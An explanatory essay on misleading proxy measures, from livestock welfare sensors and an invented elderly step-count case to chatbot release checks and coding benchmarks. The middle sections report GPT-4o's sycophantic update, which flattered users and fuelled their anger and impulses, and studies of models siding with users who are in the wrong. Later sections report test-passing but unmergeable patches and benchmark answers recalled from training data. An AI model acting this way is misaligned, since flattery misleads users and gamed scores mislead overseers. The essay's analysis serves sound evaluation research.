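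Most of these tests addressed only the first link. Researchers typically compared the sensor with a person watching the animal or with another instrument, for example by checking a thermal camera against an ordinary thermometer. They mainly tested measures of activity, feeding and drinking, physical condition and health. Dairy sensors did best on lying, standing and chewing the cud, where many reached a correlation above 0.9 with the reference or met a similar standard. They did less well on walking, on how fat or thin a cow was, and on detecting mastitis, a painful infection of the udder.

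To connect these traits with welfare, Stygar and colleagues asked a panel of experts to vote on whether each was relevant to the four principles of Welfare Quality, a leading European protocol for assessing farm animals. The principles are good feeding, good housing, good health and appropriate behaviour. Based on the votes, the products were useful for assessing feeding and health, and the accelerometers were also useful for housing. The products had little potential for assessing appropriate behaviour, which includes social behaviour and emotional state. Voting is a sensible way to sort a long list of sensors, but experts can agree that grazing time is relevant to good feeding without testing whether a cow with a normal grazing time is well fed.

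The pig review found the same gap. It divides welfare into natural living, basic health and *affective states* (an animal's emotions and moods), and it found no technology for assessing affective states. The industry instead sold mostly equipment for managing production. About 45% of the products were scales, feeders, drinkers and similar devices, and 14 of the 22 camera products estimated the pigs' weight, which can increase on schedule even when a pig is bored or frightened.

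Health is a large part of welfare, and a sensor that catches mastitis or lameness a day early spares the animal pain. But farmers are wrong to treat normal activity as proof that an animal is content, and so are dairy companies that do so on milk carton labels.

Later reviews have widened the range of sensors more than the range of things they measure. *Integrating physiological indicators and Precision Livestock Farming* matched 100 studies of livestock technology to the European Commission's proposed welfare indicators. These include deaths and disease, antibiotic use, lameness, injuries, abnormal behaviour, crowding and contact with people. An animal's distress might affect several of them, especially abnormal behaviour, but none measures how the animal feels. Lee, Tedeschi and Seo (2026), in *Biosensors in precision livestock farming in dairy production*, stress that a sensor's value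 to a farm depends on reliable interpretation and timely action as well as measurement.

A few researchers have begun to study the second link directly. *Use of animal-mounted accelerometers to identify positive welfare in dairy cattle* (Ferguson, Davison and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether the time cows spend standing and lying, and how often they switch between the two, could stand in for Qualitative Behaviour Assessment. In that method, trained observers rate the animals' demeanour with words such as "relaxed" or "fearful". It takes time and skilled staff, which many farms lack.

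This is the right kind of comparison because it tests the sensor against a judgement of the animal's state rather than another count of its movements. But the sensor would then stand in for the observer's rating, which itself stands in for what the cow feels, and errors at either point would weaken the result.

### An invented case: normal steps, worsening life

In this made-up example, Walter is 79 and lives alone. His daughter gave him a watch that sends her his daily step count and alerts her if it leaves his normal range of 2,000 to 4,000. In January he walks to the shops most mornings and sings in a choir. During the spring his hip begins to hurt. He gives up the choir, then the shops, and has his groceries delivered. The pain wakes him at night, so he paces the flat.

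| | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps outdoors | 1,900 | 1,100 | 400 |
| Steps indoors, daytime | 1,100 | 1,300 | 1,500 |
| Steps indoors, night | 100 | 600 | 1,000 |
| **Total steps (sent to his daughter)** | **3,100** | **3,000** | **2,900** |
| Pain, if someone asked (0 to 10) | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Conversations of ten minutes or more, per week | 9 | 4 | 1 |

The watch counts every step correctly, but the total falls by only 6%, so no alert goes out. A narrower range would not help much, because the total differs by much more than that between a wet week and a dry one. The total includes both steps that show Walter is well and steps that show he is in pain, and the increase in the second kind makes up for most of the decline in the first.

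Another weakness of some devices is that they keep updating what counts as normal. Suppose Walter did not pace at night and his steps fell by 2% a week. If an app compared each week's steps with the average of the previous four weeks, the drop would always be about 5%, too small to trigger an alert set at 20%. After six months he would be walking 41% less than when he started.

Several additional measures would have revealed the change, and each has its own blind spot:

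| Added measure | What it would show in Walter's case | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking him each week to rate his pain and loneliness | Both getting worse from March | He may play them down so as not to worry his daughter |
| Steps split by time of day | Pacing at night | Pain that keeps him still |
| Time away from home | Fewer outings | Loneliness in someone who goes out but talks to nobody |
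| Number of calls and visits | Contact falling from nine conversations a week to one | Contact that he does not enjoy |
| Comparison with the same person months earlier | A slow decline | Changes that cancel out in the total |
| A visit from a nurse who watches him walk | The bad hip | Distress with no physical sign |

The first option is the easiest and most direct. His daughter could ring and ask how he is, though the daily message that his steps are normal might make her less likely to.

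A ewe in Walter's position would be harder to help. As *Evaluation of Precision and Accuracy of a Cattle Behavior Sensor* notes, sheep are prey animals and tend to show few signs of discomfort or illness. A collar might record normal grazing and lying times while she favoured a sore foot, and the farmer could not ask her how she felt. Someone would have to watch how she walks, check her feet, and see whether she keeps up with the flock or stands apart. A vet could also give her a painkiller and compare her behaviour before and after. If she then moved more freely or spent more time with the others, she had probably been in pain, even though her earlier readings were normal.

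## Release checks that looked good while chatbots got worse

Asking Walter how he felt would have told his daughter more than his step count did. But asking people whether they like something can mislead someone who wants to know whether it does them good. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that test users had liked, then withdrew it within days because the chatbot had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. Anthropic had a different problem. Later that year and again in 2026, users complained that its Claude models were giving worse answers, while the company's tests showed nothing wrong.

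Both companies published accounts of what they had missed. The accounts are detailed, but each company investigated itself and chose what to disclose.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger, urge them to act on impulse and reinforce negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice.

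OpenAI had put the update through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it measured | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Expert testing, known in the company as "vibe checks" | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful to experienced staff | Some testers disliked the change in tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
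| Safety evaluations | Mostly the harm a malicious user could do, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Most of these tests assumed a user who meant harm |
| A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two replies, and usage | People may enjoy flattery |

OpenAI described the offline evaluations as a proxy for how useful the model was to users. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this had yet become part of the release process. The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for it.

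### How a thumbs-up rewarded agreement

Part of a chatbot's training is *reinforcement learning*. The developer gives the model a prompt, scores its replies using one or more *reward signals*, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely. The signals can reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to favour replies that agree with them.

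An invented example shows how the extra signal can change which reply wins. A man tells the chatbot that he will quit his job tomorrow to sell candles, and asks what it thinks. A candid reply scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on the thumbs signal. A flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If *w* is the weight on the thumbs signal, then:

total reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

| Weight on the thumbs signal | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
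|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Once the weight passes one third, the flattering reply scores higher overall, even though the main signal still gives the candid one a higher score. Training repeats this comparison over many prompts, so changing the weights can alter the model's general manner.

In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company did not say how much of the effect came from the thumbs signal.

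It is also unclear how new the signal was to OpenAI's training. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same name, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company seemed not to have trained on the clicks before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI's shorter first statement had described this kind of feedback as an ordinary part of its training.

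The A/B test counted the same kind of clicks that training had rewarded, so it was not an independent check. As Goodhart's law suggests, a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it helps anyone.

### The launch and the rollback

Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against good evaluation results and the approval of users who had tried the model. The company launched it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

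Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. That is fair, though the mistake is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI did not report how often testers had voiced similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Their doubts about this update should have counted for a lot if they rarely raised such concerns, but were weak evidence if they raised them every time.

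The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems, including deception and personality, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence of a problem was only staff judgement or imperfect measurements. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for interested users and fuller release notes. In its first statement, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better guide to whether users benefit than a click made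 seconds after reading a reply, but it still measures approval.

### Approval and benefit

Later research supports the idea that people can prefer a chatbot that serves them badly. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, of 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The models took the writer's side in 51% of the cases where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

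In experiments with 2,405 people, one exchange with a sycophantic model made participants up to 28% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, yet they preferred the sycophantic models. Willingness to apologise is also an imperfect measure of whether a model helped, since some people in a quarrel have nothing to apologise for.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompts. One prompt told the model to put accuracy ahead of agreement, another asked for mild sycophancy, a third asked for strong sycophancy, and the fourth version had no added instructions. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and then rated it. Separately, the researchers tested whether each version kept to correct answers when a user repeatedly argued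 for a wrong one.

| Version | General knowledge, no pressure | Accuracy after pressure | User satisfaction compared with the accuracy-first version (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | – |
| No added instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

People were least satisfied with the version that stayed most accurate under pressure. Their ratings did not clearly distinguish the other three, although accuracy under pressure ranged from 59.6% to 8.7%. The general knowledge test could not distinguish any of the four. A developer who checked only knowledge and satisfaction, roughly as OpenAI did, could have released the strongly sycophantic version without noticing the problem.

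Each version had only about 50 raters, so the study could have missed small differences in satisfaction. The study also does not show that people prefer wrong answers, because the participants never saw the exchanges in which the models gave in. The accuracy-first version may simply have seemed colder, and the prompts did not separate agreement from tone. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and there was no detectable difference in the quality of their final drafts across versions.

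### How researchers and developers measure sycophancy now

By late 2026 researchers had several measures to choose from. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three: how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it agrees with an opinion the user has stated, and how often it goes too far to protect the user's self-image, which is called *social sycophancy*. Other tests look at longer conversations. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes one that records how quickly and how often a model changes its position under sustained pressure.

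These measures do not always change together. Naveed and Fain found that their mildly and strongly sycophantic versions validated users at the same rate, about 94%. But when the researchers presented the same dispute from each side, the strong version told both parties they were in the right 63% of the time, and the mild version did so 41% of the time. The version with no added instructions was at least as sycophantic as both of these when it judged people's work. In 95% of comparisons with a clear difference, it gave warmer feedback after users said they liked the piece.

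The scoring has weaknesses too. A second model usually judges the replies. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one sycophancy benchmark, cites the concern that researchers typically have not checked such judges against what people perceive as sycophantic. It also cites evidence that results change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire that human or automated raters can use to rate sycophancy in conversations with no right answer. The scale includes excitement and obsequiousness, but only excitement was associated with positive views of the AI. A developer who tries to remove every sign of sycophancy could therefore lose some of the warmth that people value.

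OpenAI's later models did better on the company's own sycophancy test. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for its replacement, gpt-5-main, where lower is better. The trend across the industry is less clear. Stanford researchers retested known weaknesses of language models and found that nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after the first paper about them. Three had grown worse, including a tendency to agree with the user, according to Gubailovsky's Russian-language *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Both results could be right, since a model can improve on one form of sycophancy and get worse on another.

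### Faults that the evaluations did not show

Anthropic's trouble in 2025 began in the systems that deliver a model's answers, not in its training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped:

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 4 September |
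| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters occasionally appeared in English replies, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Word selection | 25–26 August | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4–12 September, depending on the model |

The word-selection fault shows how hard such problems can be to find. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, then picks one at random, mostly from the most likely words. Anthropic's software used a shortcut to find those words, and for certain settings the shortcut returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 hid this fault until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were on, so the same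 prompt could work once and fail the next time.

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, so their reports contradicted one another.

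Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and released them to small groups first. It said the evaluations had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a model that writes a faulty line of code may correct it after getting an error message. A test that checks only the final program records a pass, but the user has waited longer and may have paid for the extra work.

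The tests probably also missed faults because of where they ran. A test sent straight to a correctly configured server cannot detect that users' requests are going somewhere else. As one remedy, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, to catch faults like the routing error. Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported.

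### What an average hides

Even a test on the right servers could easily have missed the routing fault in its first weeks. Suppose that a model normally succeeds on 80% of requests, that a fault affects 0.8% of them, and that it makes half of the affected requests fail when they would otherwise have succeeded. The effect on the mean score is:

0.008 × 0.5 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points

A test with 1,000 questions also varies by chance. The usual size of that variation, the *standard error*, is:

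√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

The drop of 0.4 points is about a third of the ordinary noise in one test. Scores from before and after the fault both vary, so the standard error of the difference between them is larger, about 1.8 points. Reducing it to 0.2 points, so that the drop would equal two standard errors, would take about 80,000 questions in each test. Using the same questions both times would help, since the difficult ones stay difficult, but some noise would remain because a chatbot's answers also vary from one attempt to the next.

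In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, the same assumptions give a drop of 8 points. A 1,000-question test would show that drop clearly if someone ran it through the same routing during that hour.

A mean score also doesn't measure how failures are spread among users. If 1,000 people each send 50 requests and 0.8% of all the requests go to the wrong server, the bad requests could fall at random, or sticky routing could group them into runs of 20.

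| | Random | Sticky |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong server | 400 of 50,000 | 400 of 50,000 |
| People with at least one | About 330 | 20 |
| Bad requests for each of those people | About 1.2 | 20 |
| Drop in the mean score | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |

The company's average success rate is 79.6% under either kind of routing. Random routing gives a third of users a slightly worse week, while sticky routing lowers the success rate from 80% to 60% for 20 people and leaves the other 980 unaffected. The random column also shows how a fault in fewer than one request in a hundred can reach about 30% of the users of a tool like Claude Code, because each person sends many requests.

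Splitting the results into groups can reveal more than adding questions. In this example, requests succeed 80% of the time on the right servers and 30% of the time on the wrong ones. A sample of 100 requests from each would show a gap of about 50 points, with a standard error of 6 points. But someone has to think to group the results by server. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, because the change looked routine.

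Choosing test questions involves a similar compromise. Before it released GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content on prompts that resembled ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations the company chose because earlier models had handled them badly, and states that the error rates do not represent average use. Ordinary traffic gives a fair estimate of the average but contains few examples of any rare problem, whereas hard cases provide many examples but cannot show how often the problem occurs.

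### Three product changes in 2026

In March and April 2026 users again reported that Claude had got worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on 23 April, traced the reports to three changes in the product around the model:

| Change | Made | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default "reasoning effort", so the model thought for less time before answering | 4 March | 7 April |
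| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic's tests had shown that lower reasoning effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits, which the company judged a good trade. Users disagreed, but most of them kept the new default even after the company made the setting easier to see. Counting how many had changed it would therefore have made users look content.

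The code that deleted old reasoning had a bug. Engineers meant it to clear the reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. Instead it cleared the reasoning at every later step in the session, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. People found Claude forgetful and repetitive.

This error passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. It later ran its review tool on the faulty code again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the error when given enough of the surrounding code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

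The instruction to be brief limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final reply. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each did, and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. With many tests, one may show a drop by chance, but the same drop in two models makes that less likely.

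Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changed Claude Code's system prompt, to release risky changes gradually, and to have more of its staff use the public version. Testing the product matters because good results for a model do not rule out faults in the software around it. Anthropic noted in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, that its alignment tests, which look for harmful or deceptive behaviour, still centred largely on the model and not on products such as Claude Code.

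### Two different wrong variables

OpenAI needed to know whether the update was good for users, but it measured whether they approved of it. It then trained the model on a form of approval, which widened the gap between approval and benefit. Anthropic measured the average ability of its models, which did not show what service each user was getting. Training on those scores did not cause the faults, and the scores would have missed the faults even if no one had cared how high they were.

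More data would have helped Anthropic but not OpenAI. Anthropic could have found the routing fault by sending enough test questions along the same path as users' requests, and it would have needed far fewer if it had compared the servers. Ten times as many people in OpenAI's A/B test would have made the company more confident in the wrong decision. OpenAI needed to measure something else, such as whether the model kept to a correct answer when the user objected, or whether people were glad a month later that they had taken its advice.

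The companies also received different kinds of feedback from users. A thumbs-up shows that somebody liked a reply, but not why. In 2026 Anthropic said it was ultimately able to find and fix the faults thanks to users who sent reports through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples online. An engineer can run such an example on two versions of the software and see whether the result changes.

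### How much a complaint is worth

The argument against relying on complaints is that users complain whether or not anything is wrong. In both incidents, Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. Users also contradict one another. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* found that some Reddit users thought ChatGPT flattered them noticeably less, some thought it was as bad as ever, and others said the flattery had only become harder to detect.

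The writer then ran five small tests of her own, and the results mostly did not support the complaints. ChatGPT agreed only in part when she said that social media had made people happier. In a new conversation, she said that it had made them lonelier, and ChatGPT answered "Broadly, yes", with qualifications. Both replies leaned slightly towards the opinion she had given, but neither simply agreed with it. Five tests by one person cannot show that other users were wrong, particularly as their settings and earlier conversations may have differed from hers.

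Some complaints identify a real problem but give a doubtful explanation for it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to save itself money and used shorter waits as an excuse. It also describes an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions by a user, Stella Laurenzo, who found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it towards editing it straight away. Her findings fit the faults Anthropic later described, although the company's account does not confirm all of her claims.

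The content of complaints can be more informative than their number. Suppose a service with a million users gets about 1,000 complaints a week, and the total often rises or falls by 200. A fault affects 2,000 people, and 5% of them write in. The 100 extra complaints fall within the usual variation. But if 60 of them mention Thai characters in an English reply, which nobody had reported before, an engineer who reads them will know that something has broken.

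Automatic monitoring works much better when a request fails outright. On 27 November 2026, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) announced a rise in errors on requests to that model and reported a fix six minutes later. In this case, "degraded performance" meant that requests were failing. A poor answer that arrives on time does not count as an error, so somebody has to notice that it is poor.

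Often nobody notices or complains when a chatbot gets worse. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working with Claude Code sees a drop in quality and can correct it, but in an automated process the mistake may surface only several tasks later. People who enjoyed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 had little reason to complain about it.

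## Passing tests as a stand-in for usable code

People who complained about Claude Code were judging whether they could use the code it wrote. Companies that compare coding models have relied mostly on a narrower check, whether the code passes automated tests. Scores on one such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models. Researchers showed patches that had passed its tests to people who maintain the software, and these maintainers would have rejected roughly half.

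### From a bug report to a score

Open-source projects keep their code in public *repositories*, where anyone can report a bug or request a feature by opening an *issue*. To resolve the issue, a contributor writes a set of changes to the code, called a *patch*, and submits it as a *pull request*. The project's *maintainers* review the patch, often ask for changes, and *merge* it into the main code once they are satisfied.

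Researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from resolved issues in 12 Python repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. A model receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the human fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Others, called regression tests, pass both before and after the human fix, so if one fails, the model's patch has broken something else. The model gets credit only if its patch passes every test.

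Some of the problems in the original SWE-bench were unfair or impossible, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each problem, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this subset as a more reliable measure of models' "ability to solve real-world software issues".

A score of 60% means that a model's patches passed the tests for 60% of the issues. Readers can easily mistake this for the share of issues the model could have resolved for the project, which would require patches that the maintainers were willing to merge. Tests check what the code does when it runs, but not whether another programmer could follow it, whether it duplicates existing code, or how it behaves on untested inputs. Maintainers care about all of this because they have to look after the code for years.

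### What the maintainers accepted

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with maintainers' decisions. It recruited two active maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, projects that supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Nobody told them whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed from its style.

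METR asked the maintainers to review the patches as they normally would, but they could not run the project's usual automated checks on code this old, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests because the models had not been prompted to write proper ones, which made the review more lenient than a real one. The main analysis assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the automated tests.

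Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with decisions their project made years ago. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had in fact merged. They accepted 68%. Without that figure, a reader might blame the models for rejections that human patches would have received too. METR adjusted for it by division:

adjusted score = share of AI patches accepted ÷ share of human patches accepted

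A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjustment leaves the automated scores as they are, because every human patch passed the tests. METR's published gaps, 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it, imply roughly these averages across the five models:

| | Automated tests | Maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
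| Issues resolved by AI patches | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
| Human patches accepted | 100% | 68% | |
| AI result divided by human result | 58% | 34% | 24 points |

The adjusted gap has a standard error of 2.7 points, so chance in the choice of AI patches cannot explain it. The standard error excludes uncertainty in the baseline, which comes from only 47 human patches and could plausibly be between 55% and 81%. The gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with a baseline of 81%. The maintainers might also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the baseline and widened the gap.

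The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so a strict reviewer could account for some of the difference between projects.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the issue or had bugs of their own, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The tests were supposed to catch such errors, so if METR is right, they did not reliably measure even whether the code worked.

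The reasons patches failed also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had functional faults, so test scores alone would overstate the improvement. Claude 4 Opus had hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer of its patches failed the tests and more were rejected only for being badly written, an improvement that acceptance counts alone would miss.

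METR also checked whether a less demanding standard would close the gap. It counted a patch as good if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The scores were again roughly half the test-based scores.

The difference can also be expressed in terms of task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes according to the tests, but about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. Both numbers are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length.

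Passing the tests was probably a better sign of usable code for human patches than for AI ones. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches and about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the same tests. METR warns against comparing people and models directly, since the human patches had already been reviewed and revised. Still, the projects' contributors wrote these tests for code that a maintainer would also read, so they had no need to test for readability. The benchmark uses the tests without the maintainer's review.

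### How much the study can support

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest models in the study are from September 2025, and models have improved greatly since.

The evidence that maintainer acceptance rose more slowly than test scores is weak. The estimated difference was 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence either way. Test scores can still help rank models even if they exaggerate how many issues each model would resolve.

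A smaller study from August 2025, METR's *Research Update*, had found a similar gap between passing tests and being usable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. The researchers reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged as written. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Fixing those four would have taken an estimated 26 minutes each on average, compared with the 1.3 hours people had taken on the original tasks, so the model had done much of the work. METR's own staff made these judgements knowing that a model had written the code, which is one reason the later study used blinded maintainers.

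### Tests that reject good code

Automated tests can also be too strict. In early 2026 OpenAI noticed that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it wondered whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It picked out 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

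| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | The tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions |
| Tests check for things the issue did not request | 18.8% | The original patch fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the model sees a description of only one |
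| Other faults | 5.1% | |

That comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. The rest probably has fewer faults, since OpenAI had selected the problems that were hardest for its model.

This is compatible with METR's earlier check of 31 patches that failed the tests, which found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 issues. METR had not picked those patches for difficulty. A faulty test also distorts the results only when a model submits a good patch, and many of the failed patches were bad. Correcting for wrongly rejected patches barely changed METR's results.

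Tests can give an accurate overall score while misjudging individual patches. If they wrongly pass ten patches in a hundred and wrongly fail ten others, the overall score is exactly right, but a project that trusted the tests would merge ten bad patches and reject ten good ones.

Strict tests caused a further problem once models had seen the answers, since the fixes are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the human-written fix, or specific details of the problem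 statement, for at least some tasks.

A programmer who hasn't seen the answer is unlikely to guess an arbitrary name, so passing a test that requires one is partly evidence of memory. OpenAI concluded that rising scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. It stopped reporting these scores in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

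OpenAI later withdrew that advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, human engineers found 249, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. If so, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. This is possible because some tasks had tests that covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass them. The human engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice as many as the AI-assisted review did.

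Adding tests can catch more bugs, but the new tests can also reject correct code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) used 90 patches for Django, a tool for building websites, that had all passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A tougher set of tests failed 60 of them and passed 30. The researchers examined every patch and judged eight of the 60 rejected patches correct. Seven had failed over details such as the wording of a message, and one because the test itself was broken. The researchers also found that three of the 30 patches that passed both sets were wrong, because each had a bug that appeared only on inputs the tests didn't try. They had chosen the mix of patches, so these figures are not error rates for the benchmark as a whole.

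### What optimisation adds

Developers choose and train models partly by their results on tests. Under Goodhart's law, that pressure can weaken the link between a measure and its target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms by which it happens:

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | A coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest score also picks the luckiest errors | A company tries 50 versions of a model and keeps the top scorer, which did well partly by chance |
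| Extremal | The measure tracks the target in the usual range but not at the extremes | Scores follow ability up to about 80%, after which most remaining failures come from faulty tests |
| Causal | The measure and the target go together, but raising the measure does not raise the target | Well-run projects have many passing tests, so a manager orders hundreds of trivial ones |
| Adversarial | Somebody with a different aim exploits the measure | A company that wants good publicity trains its model on the benchmark's answers |

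They need different remedies. For example, retesting the winner on new problems shows whether it won by luck, but doesn't help a manager who has mistaken an effect of good engineering for its cause.

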